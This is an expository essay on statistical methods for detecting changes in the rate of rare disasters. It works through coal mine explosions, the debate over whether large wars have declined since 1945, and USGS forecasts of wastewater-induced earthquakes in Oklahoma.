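*Reversible jump Markov chain Monte Carlo computation and Bayesian model determination* (Green, 1995) reports that Raftery and Akman's model gave a Bayes factor of more than 10 trillion to 1 in favour of a change. The most probable date for the change was 10 March 1890, with a 95% interval from May 1887 to August 1895. An explosion occurred that day, and the next one on the list came almost 13 months later.

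The Coal Mines Regulation Act of 1887 is the most commonly suggested cause. According to Lancaster University's *Yearly Coal Mining Disasters* (2022), mines could store explosives underground before the Act, which also raised the minimum working age from 10 to 12. The storage rule could plausibly have affected the number of explosions, while the higher working age probably had less effect.

When a rate has changed a great deal, a known-date test will reject a constant rate at almost any date near the change. Of the 191 explosions, 119 came in the 37 years to the end of 1887, where a constant rate would put about 63. This result seems to support the Act, but splitting the record at the end of 1900 also rejects a constant rate overwhelmingly, with 135 explosions in the first 50 years against an expected 85. *Asymptotic Inference for a Change-Point Poisson Process* (Akman and Raftery, 1986)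 proposes a separate test for whether the break came at one particular date.

The year of the Act falls at the very start of the 95% interval. There were 8 explosions in the next four years, or 2 a year, which is between the old rate and the later one. This is consistent with mines taking several years to put the law into practice, but also with a gradual improvement that had other causes. The industry was growing rapidly, so the risk per miner probably fell by more than the raw counts did.

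A single changepoint may also be too few. From 1948 to 1962 there were 4 such explosions in 15 years, compared with 60 in the previous 56 years. A forecast for the 1960s based on the whole period after 1891 would have been more than three times as high as one based on 1948 to 1962. Green's method lets the number of changepoints vary. For a rougher check, Gupta and Baker suggest splitting the record at the best-fitting date and testing each part for a further break.

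### Watching events as they arrive

Raftery and Akman looked back on a finished record. A regulator or insurer usually has to judge an unfinished one, and for this the traditional tool is the cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM. Bourazas (2026), in *Statistical Process Control*, gives the usual formula for detecting a rise:

C_n = max(0, C_(n−1) + X_n − μ0 − k).

Here X_n is the latest observation, μ0 is its normal average, and k is an allowance equal to half the shift the chart is meant to detect. The chart signals when the sum C exceeds a threshold h. In normal times the allowance pulls the sum back towards zero. The sum cannot go below zero, so a later rise does not first have to offset a negative total built up during a long quiet spell.

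The same chart can detect a fall if the signs are reversed. For the coal mines, each year adds 2 to the sum and each explosion subtracts 1, because 2 is midway between the old rate of 3.1 explosions a year and the new rate of 0.9. (The best figure for Poisson counts is closer to 1.8, but whole numbers are easier to follow.) With h = 2, the chart gives a false alarm in 1855, after two years with only one explosion in total, and in 1894 it signals the real fall. With h = 3, the false alarm disappears and the signal comes in 1895, five years after the most probable date of the break.

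This example overstates how well the chart would have worked in 1887, because it uses rates calculated from the whole record, which nobody had then. The traditional chart assumes that the behaviour before and after the change is fully known. Brandenberger, Mossel and Sridhar (2025), in *Detecting Abrupt Changes in Point Processes*, call this assumption highly unrealistic in complex, changing systems.

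Adams and MacKay avoid having to specify the new rate. Their algorithm keeps track of the run length, meaning the time since the last changepoint, and holds a probability for every possible run length at once. It also needs a figure H for the chance of a changepoint in any one period. For the coal data they used 1/1,000 a week, or about one change every 19 years. Each new observation leads to the following steps:

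1. For each possible run length, calculate the probability of the new observation using only the data from that run.
2. Multiply this by the probability the run length already had, and by 1 − H, to get the probability that the run continues.
3. Add up the corresponding products with H in place of 1 − H, and assign the total to a new run of length zero.
4. Rescale all the probabilities so that they sum to 1.
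5. Add the new observation to the data for each continuing run. The new run starts from the prior.
6. Forecast the next observation by averaging the forecasts from all the runs, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose a forecaster gives 90% probability to a run containing the full old record (a = 4, b = 200) and 10% to one that has just begun, with a prior mean of 0.10 (a = 1, b = 10). Let H be 1% a year. One disaster in the next year would raise the younger run's probability from 10% to 32% and the forecast rate from 0.028 to 0.075. A quiet year would lower the younger run's probability only to about 9%. The forecast rises sharply after a disaster because the old and new rates are far apart. It also depends heavily on the prior for the new run, which has almost no data yet.

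### False alarms and detection delay

With most alarm rules, a false alarm becomes almost certain if monitoring continues long enough. *Diffusion-Based Hypothesis Testing and Change-Point Detection* (2025) therefore uses a rule's average run length, the mean time to a false alarm when nothing has changed, and weighs it against the worst-case average delay in detecting a real change. StatTools' *CUSUM and Shewhart Charts for Poisson Distributed Counts Explained* likens an average run length of 100 observations to a significance level of 1%.

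For rare disasters, both times can be very long. Suppose the hypothetical region's rate rises from 0.02 to 0.10 a year. The first disaster after the break takes 10 years on average, and there is a 37% chance that none occurs in the first decade. No statistical method can shorten this wait if disasters are the only data. Waiting for a second disaster reduces false alarms but adds to the delay.

| Alarm rule | Average years to a false alarm if the rate stays at 0.02 | Average years to an alarm if the rate rises to 0.10 |
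|---|---|---|
| Any disaster | 50 | 10 |
| Two disasters within 20 years | 202 | 22 |
| Two disasters within 10 years | 326 | 26 |
| Two disasters within 5 years | 575 | 35 |

The rule of two disasters within 20 years is a cumulative-sum chart. When the chart compares a rate of 0.10 disasters a year with 0.02, each disaster adds the logarithm of 5, or 1.61, and each year subtracts the difference between the rates, 0.08. A disaster's contribution therefore takes 20 years to fall to zero, and with a threshold of 1.61, the chart signals only if a second disaster arrives within that time. For less extreme cases, *CUSUM design for detection of event-rate increases for a Poisson process* tabulates settings for nine sizes of increase and ten average run lengths. It also finds that the standard formula for k isn't always the best choice when the chart has been running for some time before the rate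 changes.

An organisation that can tolerate only one false alarm may want a stronger guarantee. *Nonparametric Change-Point Detection for Modern Data* (2026) describes rules that limit the chance of a false alarm either before a fixed date or at any time in the future. One way to get the second guarantee is to keep a nonnegative score that starts at 1 and update it so that, if nothing has changed, its expected value is at most 1 no matter when the forecaster stops. If nothing has changed, the chance that the score ever reaches 20 is then at most 1/20.

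The likelihood ratio between rates of 0.10 and 0.02 is a score of this kind. Each disaster multiplies it by 5, and each year without one shrinks it by about 8%. It reaches 20 if two disasters occur within the first 2.8 years of monitoring, three within 22.9 years or four within 43. Reaching 20 takes at least 37 years on average if the true rate is 0.10. The guarantee also fails if the old rate was really above 0.02, which four events in 200 years cannot rule out.

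### What produces false breaks

Clustering is a common cause of false breaks. Touati and colleagues tested the worldwide record of earthquakes of magnitude 7 or more since 1918, using a measure of fit that penalises extra parameters. They accepted a changepoint in the full record but rejected one after removing aftershocks. Removing aftershocks eliminated 179 of these large earthquakes when the record extended down to magnitude 5, but only 94 when it was first limited to magnitude 7 or more, because the smaller earthquakes that linked the large ones were missing.

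The result for the hypothetical region is even more sensitive to clustering. If two disasters occurred in the last decade but the first caused the second, there was only one independent event. The probability of at least that many events under a constant rate then rises from 0.03 back to 0.22.

Changes in reporting can look like changes in danger. Hansard's *HC Deb 25 February 1991 vol 186 c367W* (1991), a written answer in the British Parliament, shows this for coal mining. Between 1979–80 and 1989–90, average deaths in British Coal's mines fell from 44 to 15 a year, while major injuries rose from 493 to 580. The government had widened the definition of a reportable injury in 1981 and again in 1986, and according to the answer, figures after 1986 are not comparable with earlier ones. A changepoint test on the injury figures could easily have detected the new definition. Deaths are harder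 to redefine, so comparing injuries with deaths is a useful check.

Choosing the date to test after seeing the data is the hardest error to notice. Suppose the hypothetical record holds six disasters in 210 years. Under a constant rate, the chance that two or more fall in the last decade is 3%, but the chance that some two of the six fall within ten years of each other is 80%. A forecaster who notices a close pair and then tests that decade is using the 3% figure when the 80% figure applies.

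Shearer and Stark simulated 1,000 earthquake catalogues in which the rate never changed, then searched each one for its most surprising cluster, trying different magnitude thresholds and cluster sizes. In 74% of the catalogues they found a cluster with a nominal probability below 5%, and in 30% they found one below 1%. The search was realistic, because researchers had already claimed that the great earthquakes since 2004 showed a worldwide increase. Shearer and Stark found that the recent concentration of earthquakes of magnitude 8 or more had about an 85% chance of appearing somewhere in a random record. *Random variability explains apparent global clustering of large earthquakes* (2011) reached the same conclusion and recommended estimating the risk from the longest possible record.

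A longer record is also more likely to contain a cluster by chance. Touati and colleagues considered 70 events in 50 days, after a history averaging one a day. In a test that treats the start of the cluster as known in advance, the cluster is significant once the history is long enough. When they accounted for searching the whole record, the probability of finding such a cluster somewhere by chance rose towards 1 as the record lengthened.

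With a new hazard, the forecaster can often take the date of the suspected change in rate from outside the event data, which is an advantage. The advantage is lost if the forecaster first notices a cluster of events and then looks for a new technology that appeared at about the right time, because several appear in most decades. It is safer to write down the suspected cause, its date and the kinds of disaster it should affect before counting any events.

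### How small a change the data can reveal

Even a well-chosen test misses many real changes when events are few. In *Bayesian regression of piecewise homogeneous Poisson processes* (2015), the physicist Diego Sevilla simulated records of 100 intervals in which the rate changed halfway through. When the rate doubled from 0.4 to 0.8 events per interval, his method found a single break in roughly the right place in only 46% of runs. Those records contained about 60 events each, twelve times as many as the hypothetical region's. In other simulations with two real breaks, the method found three or more in 38% of runs, so it can also report changes that did not happen.

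Brandenberger and colleagues prove a limit on detecting a sudden jump in the rate that then fades. If the baseline produces about B events per unit of time, chance alone moves the count by about √B. When B is large, no method can reliably detect a temporary jump much smaller than √B. For example, if 10,000 events are expected, a brief excess of 10 is too small to distinguish from ordinary variation of about 100. Jumps much larger than √B are detectable even when the baseline is unknown, as long as it changes smoothly. Their method fits a curve to the events just before a given date, projects it forward to estimate what would have happened without a jump, and compares the projection with the events that followed.

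A lasting change is easier to find because the extra events keep accumulating. Suppose the hypothetical region's rate rises from 0.02 to 0.03 disasters a year. After t years, the region will have had on average 0.01t extra disasters, while the chance variation in the count at the old rate is about √(0.02t). The excess takes 800 years to reach twice the chance variation. For a rise to 0.10, the same rough calculation gives 12.5 years, though with so few events the actual wait is often longer.

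Fromont, Grela and Le Guével (2021), in *Minimax and adaptive tests for detecting abrupt and possibly transitory changes*, work out how much larger a change in rate must be to be detectable when its details are unknown. If the rate jumps permanently, and either the date or the size of the jump is known, the smallest detectable change shrinks in proportion to 1/√L, where L measures the amount of data. If neither is known, the smallest detectable change is larger by a factor of about √(log log L), which grows very slowly with L. For a temporary change of unknown date and length, the factor is √(log L). With a million units of data, these factors are about 1.6 and 3.7, ignoring constants. If the size of the change is also unknown, knowing either when it began or that it is permanent reduces the factor from √(log L) to √(log log L).

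*Online Change Point Detection for Multivariate Inhomogeneous Poisson Processes Time Series* (2026) extends such guarantees to live monitoring of events that vary across several dimensions, such as place and time of day. Its algorithm learns the normal pattern from a training series, then compares recent observations with earlier ones at every possible split within a moving window. The paper proves limits on the false-alarm probability and the delay. The method suits hazards that produce plenty of data, such as small earthquakes or attempted cyber-attacks. A region with five disasters in 210 years has no comparable training series. Counting disasters also ignores their size, which matters a lot when losses are heavy-tailed.

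## Why a change in rare, large events is hard to detect: the record of war

War is the best-studied heavy-tailed hazard. The two World Wars began within 25 years of each other, and no war since 1945 has come close to either in size. In 1986 the historian John Gaddis called the postwar period the "long peace". Scholars using much the same records still disagree about whether the danger of a very large war has fallen or the world has been lucky.

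### A few very large wars

Lewis Fry Richardson proposed in the mid-twentieth century that wars begin according to a Poisson process and that their sizes follow a power law, meaning that the probability of a war with x deaths is proportional to x^(−α) for all x above some minimum. Clauset (2019), in *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*, tests this model on 95 wars between states that began from 1823 to 2003, taken from the Correlates of War database. Both parts of the model fit the data. The power law holds for the 51 wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, with α = 1.53. The chance that a war exceeds a given size is therefore proportional to size^(−0.53), so wars at least ten times as deadly are only about 3.4 times as rare.

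With α below 2, the theoretical average size is infinite, and the average of a real sample does not converge as the sample grows. Clauset imagines that the heights of Americans follow a power law with the usual average of 1.7 metres. About 180 million people would be 17 centimetres tall, and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Anyone walking past them in random order would see long runs of tiny people before a giant appeared, and might conclude during such a run that Americans were shrinking. Runs of small wars between very large ones arise in the same way.

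*Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) offers a reason for the heavy tail. For wars since 1946, the researchers divided each year's battle deaths by the previous year's. Deaths were about as likely to grow by a factor of 10 or even 100 as to shrink by the same factor. These changes compound from year to year, so a few wars become enormous. Civil wars tended to de-escalate once they were very large, but wars between states showed a continuing risk of further escalation. The finding about wars between states rests on only the 18 that lasted long enough to supply any ratios. On this account, a series of small wars is weak evidence of safety, because each may have stayed small by chance.

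*Testing the Power-Law Hypothesis of the Inter-Conflict Interval* (Okamoto, Yoshimoto and colleagues, 2023) found that the time between conflicts involving the same two states also follows a power law. With power-law gaps, the risk of a new conflict falls as peace lasts, whereas in a Poisson process it would stay constant. Two states at peace for 40 years are about half as likely to fight in the coming year as two at peace for 20. A mixture of friendly and hostile pairs could produce the same pattern, so peace itself may not lower the risk.

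### Simulating history without a change

Clauset tested for a change after the Second World War by counting "large" wars, those in the top quarter by battle deaths (at least 26,625).

| Period | Large wars begun | Average interval |
|---|---|---|
| 1823–1939 | 19 | 6.2 years |
| 1914–1939 only | 10 | 2.7 years |
| 1940–2003 | 5 | 12.8 years |

Clauset then simulated many alternative histories. Each kept the 95 real starting dates but gave every war a size drawn at random from the 95 real sizes, so a war's chance of being large was the same before and after 1940. A period of at least 64 years with five or fewer large wars occurred in 62% of these histories, and a burst as violent as 1914–1939 occurred in about 11%. Clauset concludes that both the long peace and the great violence before it could have occurred without a change in the underlying process.

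The 62% is the chance that such a quiet period occurs somewhere in the record. In the known-date test, the chance under a constant rate that five or fewer of the 24 large wars would begin in the last 64 of the 181 years is about 10%. That is much less favourable to the no-change view, though still not statistically significant. The appropriate figure probably lies between the two. The atomic bomb gives an independent reason to expect a break in the 1940s, but Gaddis named the long peace only after four decades of it. A count that begins just after the largest war on record will also nearly always seem to show improvement.

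Clauset also extended the simulations into the future. If large wars continued to begin once every 12.8 years, the real record would take about another century to fall below 95% of the simulations. The journal article behind this work, *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2018), gives a range of 100 to 140 years. Even if no large wars began after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter.

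In Popular Science's *Is War Really In Decline?*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller similarly estimated that it would take another 70 to 75 years without a war on the scale of the World Wars, about 150 in all, to indicate a decline, given a historical average of one or two a century. The rule of three also gives 150 years for a rate of two a century (3/0.02), but 300 years for one a century.

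These waiting times apply to a forecaster who looks only at the dates and sizes of wars. Clauset told Nautilus that a model that also included where wars happened and who fought them could give an answer sooner.

### Methods that do find a break

Fagan, Knight and colleagues (2020), in *Change point analysis of historical battle deaths*, looked for changes in the sizes of successive wars, including civil and colonial wars, and estimated the dates of those changes from the data. They first tried the available methods on simulated power-law data with one known break, and most reported the wrong number of breaks. Even the two they kept often reported breaks in records that had none. One reported three or more in about 64% of such records, and the other correctly reported none in only about 55%. Fagan and colleagues therefore had high confidence in a break only when both methods placed it at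 the same date.

In the full Correlates of War data, both methods placed breaks at 1913 and 1946. In Kristian Gleditsch's rival dataset, they agreed on no date for raw deaths, but they agreed on 1994 after Fagan and colleagues divided the deaths by world population. Across all the subsets of the data, 1994 was the most robust date. A change in the 1830s had weaker support, and several other breaks fell between 1910 and 1950. Wars in which no state took part showed no break.

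The break at 1946 separates the post-war years from the period that began in 1913. It is good evidence that the age of the World Wars was exceptionally violent, but it does not show that the present is safer than the nineteenth century. It also gives limited reassurance about the future. If the breaks in the 1830s, around 1910, around 1950 and in 1994 are all real, the process that produces wars has changed about once every half-century, and the change around 1910 was for the worse.

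In *Statistical sightings of better angels*, Nygård, Hjort and Cunen (2020) studied the same wars between states as Clauset, but they modelled wars of all sizes, whereas others had concentrated on the largest wars. They found that 1950 was the most likely date for a change for the better. Including every war provides more data, but the evidence for a break may then come partly from small wars, although the dispute is mainly about large ones. The date is also uncertain, since an earlier analysis by the same Oslo researchers, reported in PRIO's *The Long Peace Most Likely Began during the Vietnam War*, favoured 1965.

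Pasquale Cirillo and Nassim Nicholas Taleb, the best-known sceptics, applied the statistics of extreme values to wars from the year 60 to 2015 and found no evidence of change in their timing or size, as Fagan and colleagues recount. Michael Spagat and Steven Pinker objected that Cirillo and Taleb had not compared the periods just before and after the Second World War. This is a serious weakness because the 70 years after 1945 make up less than 4% of the record, so one model can fit the whole record well even if those years differ from the rest. Cirillo and Taleb also did not publish their data, but their more general warning that a few quiet decades are weak evidence about a heavy-tailed hazard does not depend on those data.

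### Wars, deaths and deaths per head

Spagat, Fagan and Van Weezel, in *After the Hemoclysm*, measured how often wars begin. They used Project Mars, a database of 252 conventional wars from 1800 to 2011, to compare the number of wars after 1950 with the number the earlier rate would predict.

| Wars counted | Expected 1951–2011 | Actual | Probability of so few, earlier rate taken as exact | Probability allowing for uncertainty in the earlier rate |
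|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 82 | 49 | below 0.0001 | below 0.001 |
| Above the median size (4,178 killed in action) | 40 | 28 | 0.03 | 0.06 |

Spagat and colleagues used the first of these probabilities. The last column uses the binomial test from the earthquake studies, which gives weaker evidence of a fall for larger wars. The evidence is strong under both tests for all wars together, but Spagat and colleagues' own test shows no significant change for the very largest wars.

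The choice of database also affects whether a decline is visible. The Correlates of War list of interstate wars leaves out many early wars because neither Britain nor France recognised both sides as states. It has no wars in South Asia or sub-Saharan Africa between 1816 and 1913, and it omits the Opium Wars. By its count, wars began half as often in the nineteenth century as they did later, whereas in the Project Mars database they began nearly twice as often in the nineteenth century as after 1950. Clauset's baseline therefore probably makes the nineteenth century look too peaceful, which would partly hide any later decline.

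Dividing deaths by world population strengthens the case for a decline. Van Weezel (2020), in *Decline of war or end of positive check?*, used 570 wars between and within states to compare the share of wars above various sizes before and after each possible turning point. The average probability of a decline never rose above 0.37 with raw deaths, but it passed 0.66 with deaths per head, for which the most likely turning point was 1947. The 0.37 is slightly too low because every war in the data reaches the 1,000-death threshold, one of the nine used, so that threshold could not show a decline. Without it the average would be about 0.42, which is still no evidence of a decline.

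Clauset objects that dividing war deaths by world population assumes death tolls grow in proportion to that population. Doubling the population of Canada, for example, would then raise the death toll of a war in Yemen. Population has also grown so fast that the division nearly always produces a decline. Spagat and colleagues reply that counts and rates are both useful, as they are for homicide. In 2018 India had more than 12 times as many homicides as El Salvador but less than a sixteenth of its homicide rate. Deaths per head are the right measure of one person's risk, but they can fall without any change in how wars start or grow. A war that killed a million people would have killed 40 in every 100,000 in a world of 2.5 billion, but only 12.5 in a world of 8 billion. Raw figures are the right measure for estimating the chance of another war with more than 10 million deaths.

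Battle deaths are an imperfect measure of war. Tanisha Fazal argues that better military medicine has helped more wounded soldiers survive, so battle deaths have fallen faster than the amount of fighting. Spagat and colleagues accept this for rich countries but count the lives saved as part of the decline. They also point out a bias in the opposite direction, since battle deaths exclude deaths from disease, which killed more American soldiers than the enemy did in every war before the Second World War.

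### When a test finds nothing

With events as rare as large wars, failure to detect a change in their rate is weak evidence that none occurred. Spagat and colleagues calculated that, for wars above the median size, their test would miss a real 30% fall in the rate more than half the time. Clauset acknowledges that 95 wars are a small sample and that this is partly why the long peace would have to last so long to become statistically significant.

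Clauset's own counts show that a real change can remain possible after a non-significant result. The rate of large wars after 1940 was about half the earlier rate. Five large wars in 64 years are more than five times as probable if the rate halved in 1940 as if it stayed the same. This ratio exaggerates the case for a change, because the halving was chosen to fit the data, but the record clearly does not favour a constant rate. Clauset's conclusion is more careful than many summaries of it, because it allows for a real change that was not dramatic. Opposite changes in different regions could also cancel out in a worldwide count. Clauset suggests that more frequent wars in Africa, the Middle East and Southeast Asia may have offset a real peace in Europe.

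Even a large change in the rate of the largest wars would be hard to detect. Clauset's model gives a 43% chance per century of a war at least as deadly as the Second World War. If that rate never changed, there would still be a 64% chance of 80 years without one. Ohio State University's Mershon Center reports Braumoeller's estimate for an even deadlier war, one whose battle deaths exceed 1% of the world's population. If the world continues to fight 50 wars a century, the chance of such a war in the next 100 years is about 13%. At that rate, the chance of 80 years without one is 89%, compared with 100% if such wars have become impossible. Someone who considered the two hypotheses equally likely in 1945 should now put the probability that such wars have become impossible at only 53%.

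Recent wars do not settle the matter either. These datasets all end by 2015, so they omit Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Spagat and colleagues judged that the Ukraine war was almost certainly already in the top quarter of wars by size. They calculated that their test would still find a significant fall in wars of that size unless at least four occurred in the 20 years after 2011. Clauset's measure would respond just as slowly. For 2004 to 2026, it gives an expected 3.7 large wars between states at the rate before 1940 and 1.8 at the rate since. With numbers this small, one or two extra wars could easily be due to chance. In 2025, Clauset and colleagues still described claims of a lasting post-war trend as controversial.

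### Nuclear weapons

Nuclear weapons arrived in 1945, close to the proposed breaks at 1946, 1947 and 1950. They could have made war between major powers less likely by making leaders fear the consequences. Spagat and colleagues draw on historians who give the Korean War of 1950–53 a central role. That war came dangerously close to nuclear use, and afterwards the United States and the Soviet Union competed with more restraint. This plausible mechanism makes a real fall in the frequency of large wars more credible than the counts alone would.

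The same weapons could make the next major war far worse. Suppose they cut the rate of war between major powers from one in 50 years to one in 200, but raised the average death toll from 10 million to 500 million. Expected deaths would rise from 200,000 a year to 2.5 million. The chance of 80 years without such a war would be 67% at the new rate and only 20% at the old one, so 80 years of peace would be evidence that wars had become rarer, but not evidence of the higher death toll. Pinker, a leading proponent of the view that war has declined, accepts that a war killing 100 million people or more is not astronomically unlikely in a nuclear age.

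A power law fitted to past wars cannot fill this gap. Most of the wars in Clauset's data began before nuclear weapons existed, and none became a nuclear exchange. Project Mars and the Correlates of War count only military personnel killed in battle, so they would leave out most victims of an attack on a city.

A change in severity would be just as hard to detect in the hypothetical region. If its disasters followed the same power law as wars, about 1 in 39 would be at least a thousand times as deadly as the smallest. There would be a 90% chance that none of the four disasters in the old record was that deadly. Even if the new cause tripled the share to 1 in 13, there would be a 92% chance that the single disaster since that cause appeared was below that size.

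## Revising the rate on a known cause: earthquakes in Oklahoma

Oklahoma's earthquake rate rose so steeply that within a few years researchers could identify the cause, revise the rate and check the new forecast against the next year's earthquakes, whereas a change in the rate of large wars could take a century to confirm. *2017 One‐Year Seismic‐Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States* (Petersen, Moschetti and colleagues, 2017) reports that the state averaged about two earthquakes a year of magnitude 2.7 or more between 1980 and 2000. The state had about 2,500 earthquakes of that size in 2014, 4,000 in 2015 and 2,500 in 2016. The largest recorded in the state, of magnitude 5.8, struck near Pawnee in September 2016.

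In *2016 One-Year Seismic Hazard Forecast for the Central and Eastern United States*, Petersen, Mueller and colleagues (2016) estimate that the region's earthquake records have been complete down to magnitude 2.7 since about 1980, so better instruments cannot explain the rise.

### How wastewater sets off earthquakes

Oil wells in Oklahoma also bring up about ten gallons of salty water for every gallon of oil, according to Robert Skoumal of the US Geological Survey (USGS) in the Seismological Society of America's *Plugged Wells and Reduced Injection Lower Induced Earthquake Rates in Oklahoma* (2024). Operators dispose of the water mainly in the Arbuckle Group, a deep layer of limestone and dolostone that absorbs it so readily that they don't need pumps. The Arbuckle lies directly on much older crystalline rock, called the basement, which contains faults already under stress from movements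 of the Earth's crust.

The surrounding rock presses the two sides of such a fault together, and the friction between them keeps it from slipping. Injection raises the water pressure in the Arbuckle, and the extra pressure spreads down into faults in the basement, where it pushes the two sides apart and reduces the friction. A fault that was already close to slipping then slips. *Physics-based forecasting of man-made earthquake hazards in Oklahoma and Kansas* (Langenbruch, Weingarten and Zoback, 2018) puts the injection at a depth of about 2.1 kilometres and most of the earthquakes at 4 to 9 kilometres. The pressure takes time to spread that far, so the earthquake rate responds to a change in injection only after several months.

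The response also varies from place to place because it depends on the faults below. Langenbruch and colleagues found that the same rise in pressure causes about a hundred times as many earthquakes in the most sensitive areas as in the least sensitive.

Two other processes probably contribute, according to *Oklahoma's coordinated response to more than a decade of elevated seismicity* (Murray, Brooks and colleagues, 2023). Injection deforms the rock, which shifts stress onto faults that the water pressure has not reached, and dense wastewater sinks below the wells. The shifted stress helps explain earthquakes far from any large well, such as the magnitude 5.1 earthquake near Fairview in 2016, which wells more than 20 kilometres away may have triggered. Hydraulic fracturing, or fracking, is a separate process that rarely causes earthquakes people can feel (USGS, 2016).

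### Attributing the rise to injection

A statistical test can show that the rate changed, but attributing the change to injection takes other evidence. Llenos and Michael, in *Modeling Earthquake Rate Changes in Oklahoma and Arkansas* (2013), looked at both questions. They used a self-exciting model in which the expected rate at time t is

μ + Σ K × exp(α(M_i − M_c)) ÷ (t − t_i + c)^p.

Here μ is the background rate of independent earthquakes, and the sum adds the aftershocks expected from each earlier earthquake i, of magnitude M_i at time t_i. K sets how many aftershocks an earthquake produces, α sets how much that number grows with magnitude, and c and p set how quickly the aftershocks become less frequent. M_c is the smallest magnitude in the catalogue, which was 3 for Oklahoma.

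With settings fitted to 1975–2008, the model predicted 3 earthquakes for 2009–2011 and a less than 0.1% chance of 15 or more, but 100 occurred. Llenos and Michael then tested which settings had to change. Raising both μ and K fitted the new data much better than raising either alone, even after a penalty for the extra parameter. The background rate, μ, rose from about 1 earthquake a year to about 15, and nearly half of the new earthquakes were more likely than not to be aftershocks. Injection thus both added independent earthquakes and increased the number that each earthquake set off.

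The older record held only 40 earthquakes, so the apparent change in aftershock productivity, K, might have come from sparse data. To check this, Llenos and Michael applied the aftershock parameters from the newer period to the older years and re-estimated the background rate, μ. The fit got worse because those parameters predicted too many earthquakes.

It was harder to tell whether injection caused the earthquakes in Arkansas, because the state had natural swarms long before injection began in April 2009. One swarm that started in 1982 produced more than 30,000 small earthquakes in three years. The model fitted to 1982–2008 still predicted only 243 earthquakes of magnitude 2.2 or more for 2009 to January 2012, but 529 occurred. About 85% of those during the injection years were within 6 kilometres of an active well. Operators shut the wells nearest to the swarms in 2011, and the rate then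 fell. The rise and fall together are stronger evidence that injection was the cause than the rise alone, because a natural swarm would have had to begin and end at about the same times as the injection.

To distinguish induced earthquakes (those caused by human activity) from natural ones, USGS looked for a significant change in the earthquake rate, active wells within a few kilometres and at suitable depths, and injection that was continuing or had only just stopped. Petersen and colleagues acknowledge that this evidence is circumstantial. The pre-2009 rate may itself include induced earthquakes. Murray and colleagues list only one Oklahoma earthquake of magnitude 5 or more before 2009, near El Reno in 1952, and other researchers have suggested that wastewater disposal preceded it.

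The date of the change also differed across the state. Gupta and Baker ran their changepoint model at points on a grid, using the earthquakes of magnitude 3 or more within 25 kilometres of each point. For a site near Prague, where an earthquake of about magnitude 5.7 struck in 2011, the Bayes factor for no change was 7 × 10⁻³². The most probable date of the change was 13 June 2009, with a 95% interval from December 2008 to February 2010. After removing aftershocks, they estimated a new rate of about 7 earthquakes a year, about 300 times the old rate.

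The factor of 300 is much less certain than the fact that the rate changed, because the site had no such earthquakes in the 35 years before 2009. By the rule of three, the old rate could have been as high as 0.085 a year, which would make the increase about 80-fold. This hardly matters for a forecast, since the new rate is estimated from plenty of data. A more serious weakness is that the model allows only one change. Gupta and Baker found no sign of a second change at this site, but their data ended in 2015, just before the rate began to fall.

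### Separate forecasts for one year and fifty

American building codes rely on USGS hazard maps that forecast shaking over 50 years, roughly the lifetime of a building. These maps cover only natural earthquakes. In November 2014, more than 150 people from universities, government and industry met at a USGS workshop in Oklahoma to discuss what to do about induced earthquakes. They decided that a forecast should cover only a short period, such as one year, because induced earthquakes depend on oil prices and regulations, which can change quickly. A new building code takes years to prepare and adopt, and by then the hazard it describes may have moved or disappeared.

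USGS therefore left the 50-year maps as they were and published a separate forecast for 2016. It gave north-central Oklahoma and southern Kansas a 5–12% chance of damaging shaking that year, meaning shaking at least strong enough to crack plaster and weak masonry. Parts of California had a similar chance. If the same chance held every year for 50 years, the probability of damage at least once would be between 92% and 99.8%. Using the 2016 rate in the building code would have meant designing for near-certain damage, even though the hazard was already starting to decline.

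The 50-year maps understated the hazard for people living in Oklahoma in 2016. Near some of the active areas, the one-year forecast put the hazard at more than three times the level on the 2014 map. Petersen and colleagues counted about 7.9 million people living near induced earthquakes, many of them in buildings not designed for such shaking. An emergency planner needed the one-year figure, while an engineer designing a bridge had better reason to use the long-term one.

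### How many years to count

For the one-year forecast, USGS considered four earthquake catalogues: 2015 alone, 2014–2015, 1980–2015, and the long historical record used for the 2014 map. Tests on past data suggested that windows of a year or less were the best available guide to the next year's induced earthquakes, so USGS relied mainly on the 2015 catalogue.

USGS combined the catalogues and its other choices in a "logic tree", a set of alternative models in which each branch is weighted by how widely scientists accept it. *Seismic‐hazard forecast for 2016 including induced and natural earthquakes* gave the two main branches equal weight. The "adaptive" branch did not distinguish between induced and natural earthquakes. The "informed" branch allowed for differences between them and used 21 zones where injection was the known or suspected cause.

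| Weight on "induced" in the informed branch | Zones |
|---|---|
| 100% | 16 zones, including Oklahoma–Kansas |
| 80% | Raton Basin (Colorado and New Mexico), north-central Arkansas |
| 50% | Brewton (Alabama), Sun City (Kansas) |
| 0% | Irving (Texas), until researchers published a study |

The zero for Irving shows why it was useful to keep a branch that did not depend on attributing earthquakes to a cause. Irving had 8 earthquakes of magnitude 2.7 or more in a year, and they could damage buildings whether or not anyone had established their cause.

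In the informed branch, each zone also had a time window, usually the years of injection or of unusually high earthquake rates. Outside that window, the hazard reverted to the 2014 map. At the Rocky Mountain Arsenal in Colorado, for example, the window ran from 1962 to 1979. Reverting to that map makes sense if the induced earthquakes were in addition to the natural ones, and Petersen and colleagues saw no reason to think that Oklahoma's natural rate had fallen during the surge.

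The forecast also used frequent small earthquakes to estimate the rate of rare large ones. USGS assumed that earthquakes become about ten times rarer with each one-unit increase in magnitude, up to a maximum size. It first removed aftershocks, partly because the standard method requires independent events. In the year to autumn 2015, this cut the count for the Oklahoma–Kansas zone from 3,528 to 149. A rate of 149 a year at magnitude 2.7 implies about 1.5 a year at magnitude 4.7. Petersen and colleagues warned that the full catalogue might have given a significantly higher hazard, because induced earthquakes tend to come in swarms and the method used to remove aftershocks can also remove independent earthquakes.

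### Checking the 2016 forecast

In 2016, Oklahoma had 21 earthquakes of magnitude 4 or more, and all of them fell in the area forecast to have a 5–12% chance of damage. They included the three that reached magnitude 5, near Fairview, Pawnee and Cushing. This highest-hazard area covered 31,700 square kilometres, equal to about a sixth of the state, so the forecast located the earthquakes well. But the test was not very demanding, because it mainly required earthquakes to continue where they had occurred the year before.

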